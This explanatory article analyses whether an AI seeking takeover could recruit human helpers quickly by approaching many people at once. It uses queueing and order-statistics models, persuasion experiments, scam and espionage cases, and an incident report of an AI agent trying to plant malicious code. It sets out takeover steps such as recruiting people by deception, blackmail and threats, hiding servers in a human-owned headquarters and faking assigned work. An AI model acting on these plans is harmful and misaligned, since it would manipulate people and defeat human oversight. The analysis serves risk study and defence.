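# Parallel recruitment of human helpers by an AI: speed, selection and warning time

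## Why human help is thought to slow an AI takeover, and why some disagree

A misaligned AI is one that acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. Most cases are minor, such as a chatbot that learns to tell people what they want to hear because they gave pleasing answers higher ratings. Writers on catastrophic risk worry about a much larger failure, an *AI takeover*, in which capable systems with their own goals gain so much control over property, weapons and institutions that people can no longer correct them or switch them off.

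In AI takeover scenarios, people usually help the AI. An AI system has no body and runs on hardware that somebody else owns and powers. It may need a person to move or assemble things, to sign a lease and hold a bank account, or to use the access that comes with a job. Winning people over seems slow, and part of the hope that humanity would notice a takeover in time rests on this. If that hope is sound, the need for human help is a safeguard that nobody had to design. People disagree about whether it would slow down an AI that can talk to thousands of people at once.

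### What the helpers are for

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an unusually concrete account on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2022) considers whether AI systems would win if they coordinated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside for the moment why they might. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had reasoned about systems far beyond human ability, with a "superpower" for manipulating people. Karnofsky's AIs are instead about as able as a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and their advantage is their number. He assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. The operations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred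 million copies for a year. With 7.9 billion people alive, 300 million copies would be about one for every 26 people.

People can shut down this population's servers as long as they know which data centres house them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories undisturbed, and human allies are one way to get it. The AIs win allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and through honest promises that those who help now will fare better once the AIs are in charge. The allies rent servers and acquire property. Since the headquarters would officially belong to humans, he thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. Threats might also bring in a few people in high positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

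In this account, human help is useful but not strictly necessary. An AI might rent server space by posing as an ordinary customer, or stay on a company's machines and fake the work it is supposed to be doing. Robots could take over some of the physical labour. The need for people therefore shrinks as robots improve and as more business takes place online. It can also be small from the start. In Karnofsky's variant where humanity has built very few AIs, a single system breaks into some servers, copies itself, recruits "a few human allies" and grows from there.

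### The slow-step argument

The need for people gives rise to an argument for optimism. Its premises and conclusion are these:

1. Some stages of a takeover need people.
2. People help with such things only after they have come to trust whoever is asking.
3. Trust takes weeks or months to build.
4. Defenders therefore get warning before the takeover is complete.

The claim that some stages need people seems likely to hold for now but less likely to hold later, for the reasons just given. It also doesn't specify how many people are needed, and what a group of helpers can accomplish together (their *capability*) may have little to do with how many they are. The claim that help requires trust depends on the helpers' motives. People who would help for pay, out of conviction or out of attachment to an AI wouldn't need to be persuaded first, so this claim fails to the extent that such people exist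 and hold useful positions.

There is decent evidence that building trust takes weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, describes romance-baiting scams, in which organised crime syndicates force trafficked workers to build emotional intimacy with victims over weeks of text conversation before pressing them into fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. The syndicates take this long despite a strong commercial reason to hurry. But they want large sums from each victim. A smaller favour might need less groundwork, so the time it takes to win one person's cooperation probably varies a great deal with the request.

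The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes makes the more theoretical case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She reasons that our ancestors gained both by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what somebody does in a short exchange. But friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than brief messages do, and AI removes the shortage of time for personal conversation that has limited persuasion so far. One of Barnes's milestones is a "companion bot" with which a person has a roughly even chance of forming an emotional bond after some months. If a bond forms, the bot affects that person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. She gave a 30% chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long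 periods, though she called her numbers "very made-up". She also expected such systems to take several years to spread and have an impact, so they would be relevant only if AI progress was fairly gradual.

Barnes, though, was writing about opinions and ideologies across a whole society, while the slow-step argument is about helpers for a hostile AI. The months she gives are the time it takes about half of people to bond, so the fastest one in a thousand could bond far sooner without making her wrong. The years she gives for spread have also been passing since 2021. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that AI companies already have access to almost a billion people through their chat interfaces. If that is even roughly right, much of the delay Barnes had in mind comes before any takeover attempt begins and would not slow the attempt itself.

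The conclusion also assumes that somebody can see what is happening during the delay, since otherwise the delay gives no warning. The premises do not establish this, and weeks of private text conversation are not very visible. *Warning time*, the interval between when defenders can recognise a recruitment campaign and when it yields the capability sought, could be short even if every recruitment is slow.

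### The parallel-recruitment reply

Those who disagree accept that a typical person is slow to win over, but they argue that an AI does not have to win over a typical person. Karnofsky provides the numbers for this argument. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes the strategy, in which an AI would back "a portfolio of human proxies" and give more support to those who make progress. The full argument has five premises, each of which depends on a different question of fact.

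1. *An AI can hold many conversations at once.* This is the easiest premise to grant. What it buys is less clear, because more conversations raise the number of helpers gained per day (*throughput*) without shortening the time from first contact with one person to usable help from that person (*latency*). The test is how the two combine into the time it takes to assemble a first group.
2. *People differ in how fast they comply.* Averages cannot settle this. It takes evidence about the quickest people: how long they need, and whether some of them would have agreed at the first request with no change of mind at all.
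3. *An AI can find the fast few.* Suppose one person in 10,000 would help within a day. That is worth something only to an AI that can predict who the person is, or that can approach all 10,000. So the premise depends on how well anyone can tell in advance who will give way, and on how many already willing people there are to find.
4. *A few are enough.* Here the question is whether a handful of quick recruits would have the skills, the positions and the reliability that the AI's plan requires.
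5. *Defenders respond too late.* This depends on how soon the people who refuse report the approach, how soon somebody recognises a pattern in the reports, and how long it then takes to stop the campaign (the *response time*).

These factors trade off against each other, so it would be a mistake to assess them separately and multiply the results. Approaching more people makes an early yes more likely, but it also leads to more refusals, and anyone who refuses could report the approach to the police or a newspaper. People should comply with a smaller request sooner, but each helper then contributes less.

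The evidence that proponents offer also supports only part of the reply. The LessWrong post cites "AI psychosis", cases in which people act in the interest of a chatbot persona and in ways that conflict with their earlier behavior, but acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. The cases suggest that some people are highly susceptible to today's systems. They provide little evidence about how quickly the people's behavior changed, and even less about whether the same people could carry out a demanding task for somebody else.

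Part of this dispute draws on the Spanish conquests, which Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, used to argue that a small force with a modest edge can sometimes overrun a far larger society. Kokotajlo says Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men; Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter, gives 600, with sixteen horses and ten cannon. Cortés gained allies who resented Aztec rule on his way inland, and Kokotajlo puts his force for the final assault in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, dates the alliance with the city of Tlaxcala after July 1520. The usual account puts it in the autumn of 1519, within months of the landing, which if anything helps his case. So an outsider can gather allies quickly where people already have a grievance. But Cortés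 made agreements with rulers who brought whole armies, which is very different from persuading thousands of strangers one by one, and his campaign took two years in plain view. Alliances were also not the only reason he won. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands in the capital in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists firepower, horses and the conquerors' audacity alongside divisions within the empires.

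### The view that society pushes back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* begins with a disagreement between the writer and a friend. The friend thinks the market for power is mostly efficient, so nobody should expect to find large amounts of it unclaimed. In the friend's view, an intruder can take over a server suddenly, but a society resists because people adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they cannot explain.

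The writer answers with Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, who took power in societies that could also push back. As a reply to "it cannot be done" this works. On speed it gives the friend a good deal of what he wants. Lenin, the writer admits, spent years failing until war handed him an opportunity, and an AI could spend years failing too. Religions find converts hard to get, the post concedes, and owe most of their growth to high birth rates, conquest or adoption. An AI on that schedule would leave defenders years in which to notice something. (The writer does not actually expect a takeover to go through human proxies, and thinks there are far quicker paths.)

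Karnofsky is more pessimistic about timing. He guesses that there would be some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them soon enough. He compares the AIs to a discontented population before a civil war or revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks and then quickly starts fighting once it sees a chance to win together. He thinks the full scale of the threat could stay ambiguous even after people had found an AI headquarters. However, the sudden shift he describes is among millions of AIs that are already in place, so it does not show that AIs could recruit people quickly. If Karnofsky is right, the recruiting could be quite slow and people might still not respond adequately.

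The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest published case that human institutions adapt slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because people and organisations have to change their habits before they benefit much from a new technique. Electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign the whole layout of their plants.

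That argument is about adoption, and it applies poorly to recruitment by a hostile AI, which needs some individuals to agree to help but doesn't need a firm to reorganise. Slow institutions might even help such an AI, since an organisation that takes years to adopt a tool may also be slow to respond to an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor call the slow pace of regulation a problem. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that institutions "will have to react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". The argument made by the friend in the LessWrong post depends on institutions actually doing this, but Narayanan and Kapoor are stating a requirement, not predicting that institutions will meet it.

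They also make a prediction more directly relevant to recruitment, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They object to tests in which subjects who give way lose nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that goes to charity. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts much of what they say about slow institutions but argues that the persuasion forecast is already failing. It cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, with arguments tailored to the individual, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates, and it mentions suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reports on four larger experiments that have appeared since, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In these, AI systems beat expert humans at text-based persuasion,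 both on policy questions and on how much money people would give to charity. The humans could match the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it.

None of this evidence fully tests the forecast. Changing one's mind about a policy requires little sacrifice, and people give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out. The suicides were plainly against the interest of those who died, but individual cases do not show how an AI compares with a trained human.

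The parallel-recruitment reply could also hold even if the forecast is entirely right. It requires only an AI that persuades about as well as a trained person, provided that the AI runs in a great many copies and a few people in the population are persuaded early. The reply would be weakened by evidence that even the quickest people need weeks before they agree to anything serious, however many people an AI asks.

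## Latency, throughput and the time to a first group of helpers

An AI that talks to more people at once gains helpers at a higher rate. Whether it also gets its first helpers sooner depends on how much recruitment time varies from person to person. Probability theory explains why, and when talking to more people stops helping. All the recruitment figures below are illustrative, not estimates of how real people would behave.

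### Why parallel work doesn't speed up a single task

Computer engineers use *latency* for the time one operation takes from start to finish, and *throughput* for the number of operations completed per unit of time. Suomela's *Programming Parallel Computers*, a set of lecture slides from Aalto University in Finland, illustrates the difference with the university itself. A master's degree there takes about two years, and about 1,960 students complete one each year. If the university taught one student at a time, it would produce one graduate every two years. Teaching thousands of students at the same time increases the number of graduates per year, but each degree still takes about two years.

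An AI that holds 10,000 recruitment conversations at once instead of one has 10,000 times the throughput, other things being equal. This doesn't change its latency, the wait for usable help from any one person.

According to *Pipelining and Parallelism*, course notes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, N workers can finish a task N times faster if it splits into N equal, independent parts. If each part has to wait for the one before it, working in parallel raises throughput but doesn't shorten the response time. Winning someone's cooperation seems to be mostly a chain of dependent steps. Ten copies of an AI could write to the same person, but that person would still read one message at a time, and trust comes partly from seeing that the other side has kept its earlier promises.

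### Little's law

A theorem from the study of queues connects throughput to the number of conversations in progress. In its general form, it covers anything that items enter, spend time in and then leave. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, state it as

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per unit of time, and W is the average time an item spends there. In one of their examples, a semiconductor factory starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average, so a wafer must take 45 days on average to get through.

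If N items arrive at and leave a system over T days, and spend a combined total of A days inside it, then the average number of items present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T, and the average stay is A/N. Little's law follows because A/T = (N/T) × (A/N). John Little, who published the first proof in 1961, explains the intuition in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011) by noting that a customer in a queue adds to the count while also accumulating waiting time.

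Suppose that an AI can hold 10,000 conversations at a time, that each lasts 60 days, and that 1% of the people it approaches agree to help at the end of their conversation. By Little's law, it can start 10,000 / 60, or about 167, conversations a day. It therefore gains about 1.7 helpers a day, or roughly 600 a year. But it has no helpers before day 60, because no conversation has finished by then.

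Changing the schedule doesn't bring in the first helper before about day 60. If the AI opens all 10,000 conversations on the first day, 100 helpers arrive together on day 60. If it opens 167 a day, the first helper arrives at about day 60 and the tenth at about day 66.

Throughput can rise a great deal without the first helper arriving any sooner. Most people who refuse would probably do so early, which frees capacity for new conversations. If the 99% who refuse do so after five days on average, the mean length of a conversation falls to about 5.6 days, and the same capacity allows some 1,800 starts and 18 helpers a day. That is more than ten times the earlier rate, but the first helper still arrives on day 60.

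Little's law is therefore a poor guide to how a campaign begins. Little and Graves state it for steady conditions, which a new campaign has not reached. Little later showed that the formula also holds exactly over a limited period if all three averages come from that period, but this doesn't make it a forecast. Over the first 60 days of a campaign with 167 starts a day, the number of conversations in progress climbs evenly from zero to 10,000, so the average is 5,000. By then the conversations have lasted 30 days on average, and 167 × 30 is about 5,000, so the law holds even though the AI still has no helpers.

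### When some people are quicker than others

The 60-day wait came from assuming that everybody takes equally long. Let F(t) be the share of eventual helpers who have already helped within t days of first contact. If an AI approaches N people on the same day and a share p of them ever comply, the expected number of helpers by day t is N × p × F(t). The k-th helper arrives at about the time when this number reaches k, which is when

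F(t) = k / (Np).

If an AI approaches N people and a fraction p eventually help, the k-th helper arrives at roughly the k/(Np) quantile of the helpers' latency distribution. The first ten helpers are therefore the quickest tenth if 100 people eventually help, but the quickest thousandth if 10,000 do. People that quick may be very unlike the average helper.

The *order statistics* of a sample are its values sorted from smallest to largest. On average, the k-th smallest of n values lies at the k/(n + 1) quantile, which is close to k/n unless n is small. *Competition of many searchers* (Lawley, 2023) reviews a version of this problem from physics and biology, in which many "searchers" look for a target and the first few to find it determine what happens.

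To apply the formula, we assume that latency follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. We set the median at 60 days and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, at 1, so about two thirds of the people who comply take between 22 and 163 days. The compliance rate stays at 1%.

- With 10,000 people approached, 100 will eventually comply. The tenth helper comes at the 10% quantile, which is 60 × e^(−1.28), or about day 17. The fiftieth comes at the median, day 60.
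- With 1,000,000 people approached, 10,000 will eventually comply. The tenth helper comes at the 0.1% quantile, which is 60 × e^(−3.09), or about day 3.

These are typical values, and actual times would vary by chance. In the campaign with 10,000 people, the tenth helper would arrive between day 12 and day 22 about 90% of the time.

The table compares this with two other cases. In one, every latency is exactly 60 days. In the other, everyone needs an extra 30 days.

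| Latency among those who comply | 10th helper, 10,000 approached | 50th helper, 10,000 approached | 10th helper, 1,000,000 approached | 50th helper, 1,000,000 approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median 60 days, σ = 1 | day 17 | day 60 | day 3 | day 5 |
| Exactly 60 days for everyone | day 60 | day 60 | day 60 | day 60 |
| The same lognormal plus 30 days | day 47 | day 90 | day 33 | day 35 |

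If everyone takes 60 days, approaching a hundred times as many people gives the AI a hundred times as many helpers on day 60 and none before. If everyone needs an extra 30 days, the larger campaign still gets its tenth helper two weeks earlier than the smaller one, but it can't get under 30 days. (This doesn't depend on the longer median. If the 30 days replace half of the typical wait, so that the median stays at 60, the tenth helper comes at about day 38 or day 31.)

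Talking to more people in parallel therefore shortens the wait for a first small group of helpers only if some people are quick. The wait for most of the pool stays about the same. In the lognormal example, half of the eventual helpers take more than 60 days whether there are 100 of them or 10,000.

The gains from approaching more people also shrink as the number grows. Going from 10,000 people to a million brings the tenth helper forward by about 14 days, while going from a million to 100 million saves less than two more days. Because N and p appear in the formula only as the product Np, an AI that could find people twice as likely to comply, and just as quick, would do as well as one that approached twice as many.

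All this assumes that the AI can approach everyone on the same day, which takes as many simultaneous conversations as there are people. An AI limited to 167 starts a day would need more than 16 years to approach a million people. Starting gradually delays even a small campaign. Tung and Lawley (2025), in *First passage times with fast immigration*, give a formula for the k-th arrival when searchers enter at a constant average rate. With 167 starts a day and the same lognormal latencies, the formula puts the tenth helper at about day 41 and the fiftieth at about day 87, compared with days 17 and 60 if all 10,000 conversations start together. This limit would barely affect Karnofsky's population of several hundred million AI copies, but it might slow a single system that had just broken into a few servers for a long time.

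### Minimum latency

The lognormal distribution has no shortest possible time, so if N is large enough the model predicts a helper within a minute or even a second. Real requests take longer because somebody has to read the message, and may have to travel, wait for a payment to clear or wait for their next shift at work. The *minimum latency* of a request is the shortest time in which anyone could be brought to help with it, however many people an AI asks.

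*Extreme first passage times of piecewise deterministic Markov processes* (Lawley, 2019) describes the same difficulty in physics, where a searcher's movement is commonly modelled as diffusion, like the spread of ink in water. Diffusion gives every searcher some tiny chance of covering any distance in any time, so the wait for the first of N searchers falls towards zero as N grows. But a searcher with speed v needs at least L/v to cover a distance L. The error rarely matters for an individual searcher, because it affects only the extreme tail of the distribution, but the fastest arrivals "depend precisely on these tails".

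Lawley then analyses the case where there is a shortest possible time, t₀. As N grows, the time of the first of N arrivals approaches t₀ but never falls below it, and the same is true of the second, the tenth or any other fixed place in the order. If a share q of searchers take exactly t₀, the probability that at least one out of N arrives at t₀ is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 would help at the minimum latency. An AI that approaches 10,000 people then has a 63% chance of reaching at least one such person. If it approaches a million, it can expect to reach about 100 of them, and asking more people can't bring the first helper any sooner. In a large enough campaign, the wait for the first few helpers is therefore close to the minimum latency, and defenders can learn very little about it from the median.

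A rule that applies to everybody, such as a waiting period before a new employee gets sensitive access, delays the quickest recruit as much as the slowest, provided it starts after the AI's first contact. Making the average person more sceptical does much less for early warning if a few people remain as easy to recruit as before.

### How far to trust the numbers

The weakest part of the calculation is the left tail of the latency distribution, which describes the quickest few people. In the campaign with a million people, the time to the tenth helper depends on the quickest thousandth of those who comply. A study in which 200 people complied would include, on average, 0.2 people that quick. The "day 3" in the table therefore comes almost entirely from assuming a lognormal distribution with σ = 1. With the same 60-day median, the tenth helper would arrive at about day 13 if σ were 0.5, and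 within 14 hours if it were 1.5. Researchers could narrow down σ by studying ordinary cases, but they would still have to assume that the distribution keeps its shape far beyond their data.

Lawley's review shows how much the wait for the first arrival depends on the chance of very early arrivals. For diffusing searchers that start some way from the target, the chance of arriving within a short time t shrinks extremely fast as t gets smaller, and the average wait for the first arrival falls only as 1/ln N, where N is the number of searchers. Going from 10,000 searchers to a million then cuts the wait by only a third. If the chance of an early arrival instead shrinks like t^m for some fixed number m, the wait falls as N^(−1/m). With m = 1, a hundred times as many searchers cut the wait to a hundredth.

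Tung and Lawley note that, for a searcher hopping between the points of a network, m is the smallest number of hops needed to reach the target. If winning someone over is also a series of steps, each taking a random amount of time and none of them skippable, the benefit of asking more people depends heavily on the number of steps. When N is already large, asking a hundred times as many people cuts the wait for the first helper by a factor of about 100 if there is one step, about 5 if there are three, and only about 1.6 if there are ten. Parallel recruitment should therefore help most with requests that someone can agree to in a single message, and much less with roles that require a long sequence of commitments. This is an argument by analogy, since nobody knows whether the steps in human trust have the right kind of randomness, but it gives a reason to expect that asking more people helps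 less when the request is more serious.

The formula also treats the conversations as independent, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that. First, copies of one AI would probably share a way of talking and a set of blind spots, so they could fail together. If there is an even chance that the AI's approach works on 2% of people and an even chance that it works on nobody, the expected compliance rate is still 1%. But half of the time no helper ever arrives, however many people the AI asks.

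The people approached may also affect one another, since a helper might bring in friends and someone who refuses might warn others. *Extreme First-Passage Time of Many Interacting Particles* (Bao, 2026) shows that, for diffusing particles, the effect on the first arrival depends on the kind of interaction. Many short-range interactions can't make the first arrival faster than the 1/ln N scale, and pure repulsion between particles doesn't delay it as long as nothing else drives them away from the target. But in a narrow channel where all the particles behind push the leader forward, the wait can fall as fast as 1/N. These results don't describe people. In particular, Bao's model has no counterpart to a public warning that ends thousands of conversations at once, which is the kind of connection defenders would most like to know about.

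Finally, N has a ceiling, which is low for some requests. If almost anybody could do the job, the ceiling is a large part of humanity, and in the lognormal example the tenth helper would arrive about eight hours after an AI had approached all eight billion people alive. If the job needs one of 2,000 people with a particular kind of access, a 1% compliance rate leaves about 20 potential helpers. The first would arrive at about day 12 and the tenth at about day 60. Approaching a million people without that access would not shorten the wait.

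## How long it takes to win one person's cooperation

A 60-day latency would be the sum of several shorter waits. A recruiter has to make contact, then find out what the person can do and whether they are likely to go to the police. The person has to come to trust the recruiter. The recruiter may make a small request before the real one, and the person then needs time to do what they agreed to do. An AI could shorten some of these steps much more than others.

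An AI would save the most time on its own side of the conversation, because it can read a long correspondence and answer it within seconds. It can't make the other person check their phone more often, skip work or sleep less. It is harder to say whether an AI could speed up trust, and much of the disagreement about speed depends on what makes trust grow. If trust grows with hours spent talking, an AI that is free all day could fit months of ordinary acquaintance into a week or two. If it grows with the number of times somebody has kept a promise or done good work, writing quickly barely helps, because those occasions take time to arise.

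In published experiments and cases, people gave some kind of help after anywhere from a few minutes to more than a year. Much of that variation seems to depend on how much was asked of them.

### Requests that take minutes

The best measurements are of requests that require almost nothing of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark summarised in *Import AI 462*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

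Compared with the control conversations, 132 ordinary crowd workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though they had chosen the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, which brought the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters to 0.0 points (95% confidence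 interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

The AI's edge over experts therefore seems to come from saying more in 14 minutes. An AI pretending to be a person would have to give up most of that edge, since no person can type 294 words in a second. But it would still argue about as well as an elite debater, and the parallel-recruitment reply requires no more skill than that.

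For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or an AI for a median of ten minutes, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

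The threefold figure is a poor guide to how many more helpers an AI would win, because it measures money given and a recruiter cares mainly about how many people say yes. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The AI's advantage in money was much larger because its donors also gave larger gifts.

Changing an opinion or making a donation also differs from being recruited. The participants risked nothing, since the researchers supplied the money and the charity was a familiar one. They had all signed up for a paid study, and their part was over within minutes. Somebody who helped a hostile AI might have to act days later, without the AI there to encourage them, and perhaps hide what they were doing from an employer or a spouse.

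The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it. If recruits' willingness to help fades in the same way, an AI would have to use them soon or keep talking to them. By Little's law, longer conversations would leave less capacity for new people.

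In earlier experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues looked more closely at the step from opinion to action. They had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for an average of seven minutes. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

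The versions of the AI conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected, so this is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who already did. The AI got sympathetic people to act in a few minutes, but these results give less reason to think that it could get unsympathetic people to act quickly.

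The same experiments also measured effort by letting participants click on a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with the AI added 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. I don't expect a single weak result to settle much, but the effect was small even though clicking takes very little effort.

 

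### A small favour after a week

Gressel and colleagues tested a longer relationship, in which an AI agent imitated the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting scam, with the conversations restricted to friendship. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, mostly from a university community, 22 finished. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was the agent, which was built on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The participants didn't know that either partner was an AI.

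At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the person (p = 0.007 on a score that combined three questionnaires). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for how connected they felt (p = 0.020). They also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The evidence that people warmed to the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they would have depended on it, and people would probably need to do both before agreeing to a risky favour.

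On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game app, so some of the gap could come from the difference in apps. The numbers are also very small. An exact test for paired data gives p = 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and p = 0.18 if none of them did.

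The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and would probably do better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would do against an expert.

The study provides even less information about how long it takes to win cooperation, because the researchers fixed the date of the request. Nobody asked for the favour on the first day, so the study can't show how much the week of conversation contributed. Some of the ten who agreed might have installed a free app within an hour of meeting the AI. The other twelve or so declined even after a week, although the request was tiny.

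The study does offer some support for the view that emotional trust grows with hours of attention. Participants had to spend only an hour and three quarters with each partner over the week, but many spent longer, and one described the AI's company as "almost addictive". The AI kept to a human pace, pausing before its replies and staying silent overnight, so its success can't have come from the volume of information that beat the debaters.

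Real romance-baiting scams still take weeks or months, even though the criminals work in parallel. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, and one worker in such an operation manages dozens of conversations at once. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. They described greater fluency, work in more languages and, in some pilots, more victims per worker. These gains mostly increase the number of victims an operation can handle, and the interviews don't establish whether any one victim now gives way sooner.

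This is only modest evidence that the process has to take weeks. The researchers had not heard of any syndicate that had automated the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than AI models. The final request was also for a sum that often ruins the victim, and senior staff took over the conversation to make it.

### Months and years

Espionage is closer to what a hostile AI might want, since the helper risks prison or worse. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, a KGB manual told officers to build credibility with a target over "months or even years". Individual cases vary widely, and the time isn't always spent on persuasion.

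Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, cooperated quickly. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that a recruiter for a Shanghai think tank first contacted him in February 2017, when his consulting business was failing. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, says in *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* that he met his contact in Shanghai in March and April and quickly concluded that the man worked for Chinese intelligence. On 5 May, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), Mallory wrote to him: "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid." The FBI arrested Mallory on 22 June, after he had sent at least two classified documents. Winning his cooperation therefore took less than five months, including two trips to China.

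Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer, took much longer, though he needed no persuading. According to Royden's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003), Tolkachev first approached the CIA's chief in Moscow in January 1977. After several more approaches, he handed over his first pages of intelligence that December. A CIA officer first spoke to him by telephone in March 1978 and first met him on 1 January 1979, almost two years after he had volunteered. For most of that time, the CIA worried that he was a trap, because the KGB often sent false volunteers to expose American officers.

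An AI would have a similar problem, since an eager helper might be a police officer or a journalist. Reading and writing faster wouldn't solve it. The AI could decide to take the risk, which would be reasonable if a trap would only end one conversation, but much less so if it would expose the whole plan. How long the AI spends assessing people therefore depends partly on how much it has to reveal to them. A less cautious recruiter could have cut the delay with Tolkachev from two years to perhaps a few days, even though Tolkachev would have been no more willing to help.

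Trust took longer to win in the attack on XZ Utils, a free data-compression program that many Linux systems include. In 2021, an unpaid developer named Lasse Collin maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution from "Jia Tan", the name the attacker used, to 29 October 2021, and The Intercept (2024) also reports contributions since at least late 2021. Eight months after the first contribution, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 December 2022, after 14 months, Tan could change the code directly. Tan added the malicious code on 23 February 2024, after nearly 28 months, and a developer announced its discovery five weeks later.

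The part of this operation that required Collin's trust took at most 14 months, though people often describe the whole operation as a two-year effort to win one maintainer's trust. It isn't clear from the dates alone why Tan waited another 14 months before attacking. Collin gave access to someone who appeared to be a useful colleague, without ever agreeing to help an attacker. That kind of cooperation is presumably easier to obtain than knowing help with a crime.

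An AI could have written Tan's contributions much faster, but Collin would have had no more free time to review them. In June 2022 he wrote that "things happen in small steps". He came to trust Tan through a record of work, which took time to build. An AI could build such records with many projects at once, but that wouldn't gain it a first foothold any sooner.

*Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an AI agent that tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project during a cybersecurity test between 25 and 28 July 2026. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent had only days, compared with the more than a year Tan had taken, so its failure fits the idea that this kind of trust is hard to rush. But this was one attempt, and AISI ended the test on 28 July, so nobody knows what the agent would have achieved with more time.

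These cases are a poor basis for an average because they became public when somebody got caught or an intelligence service later chose to tell the story. Quick recruitments that nobody discovered are missing. Human recruiters also lose time to travel, office politics and caution, and an AI could avoid some of these delays.

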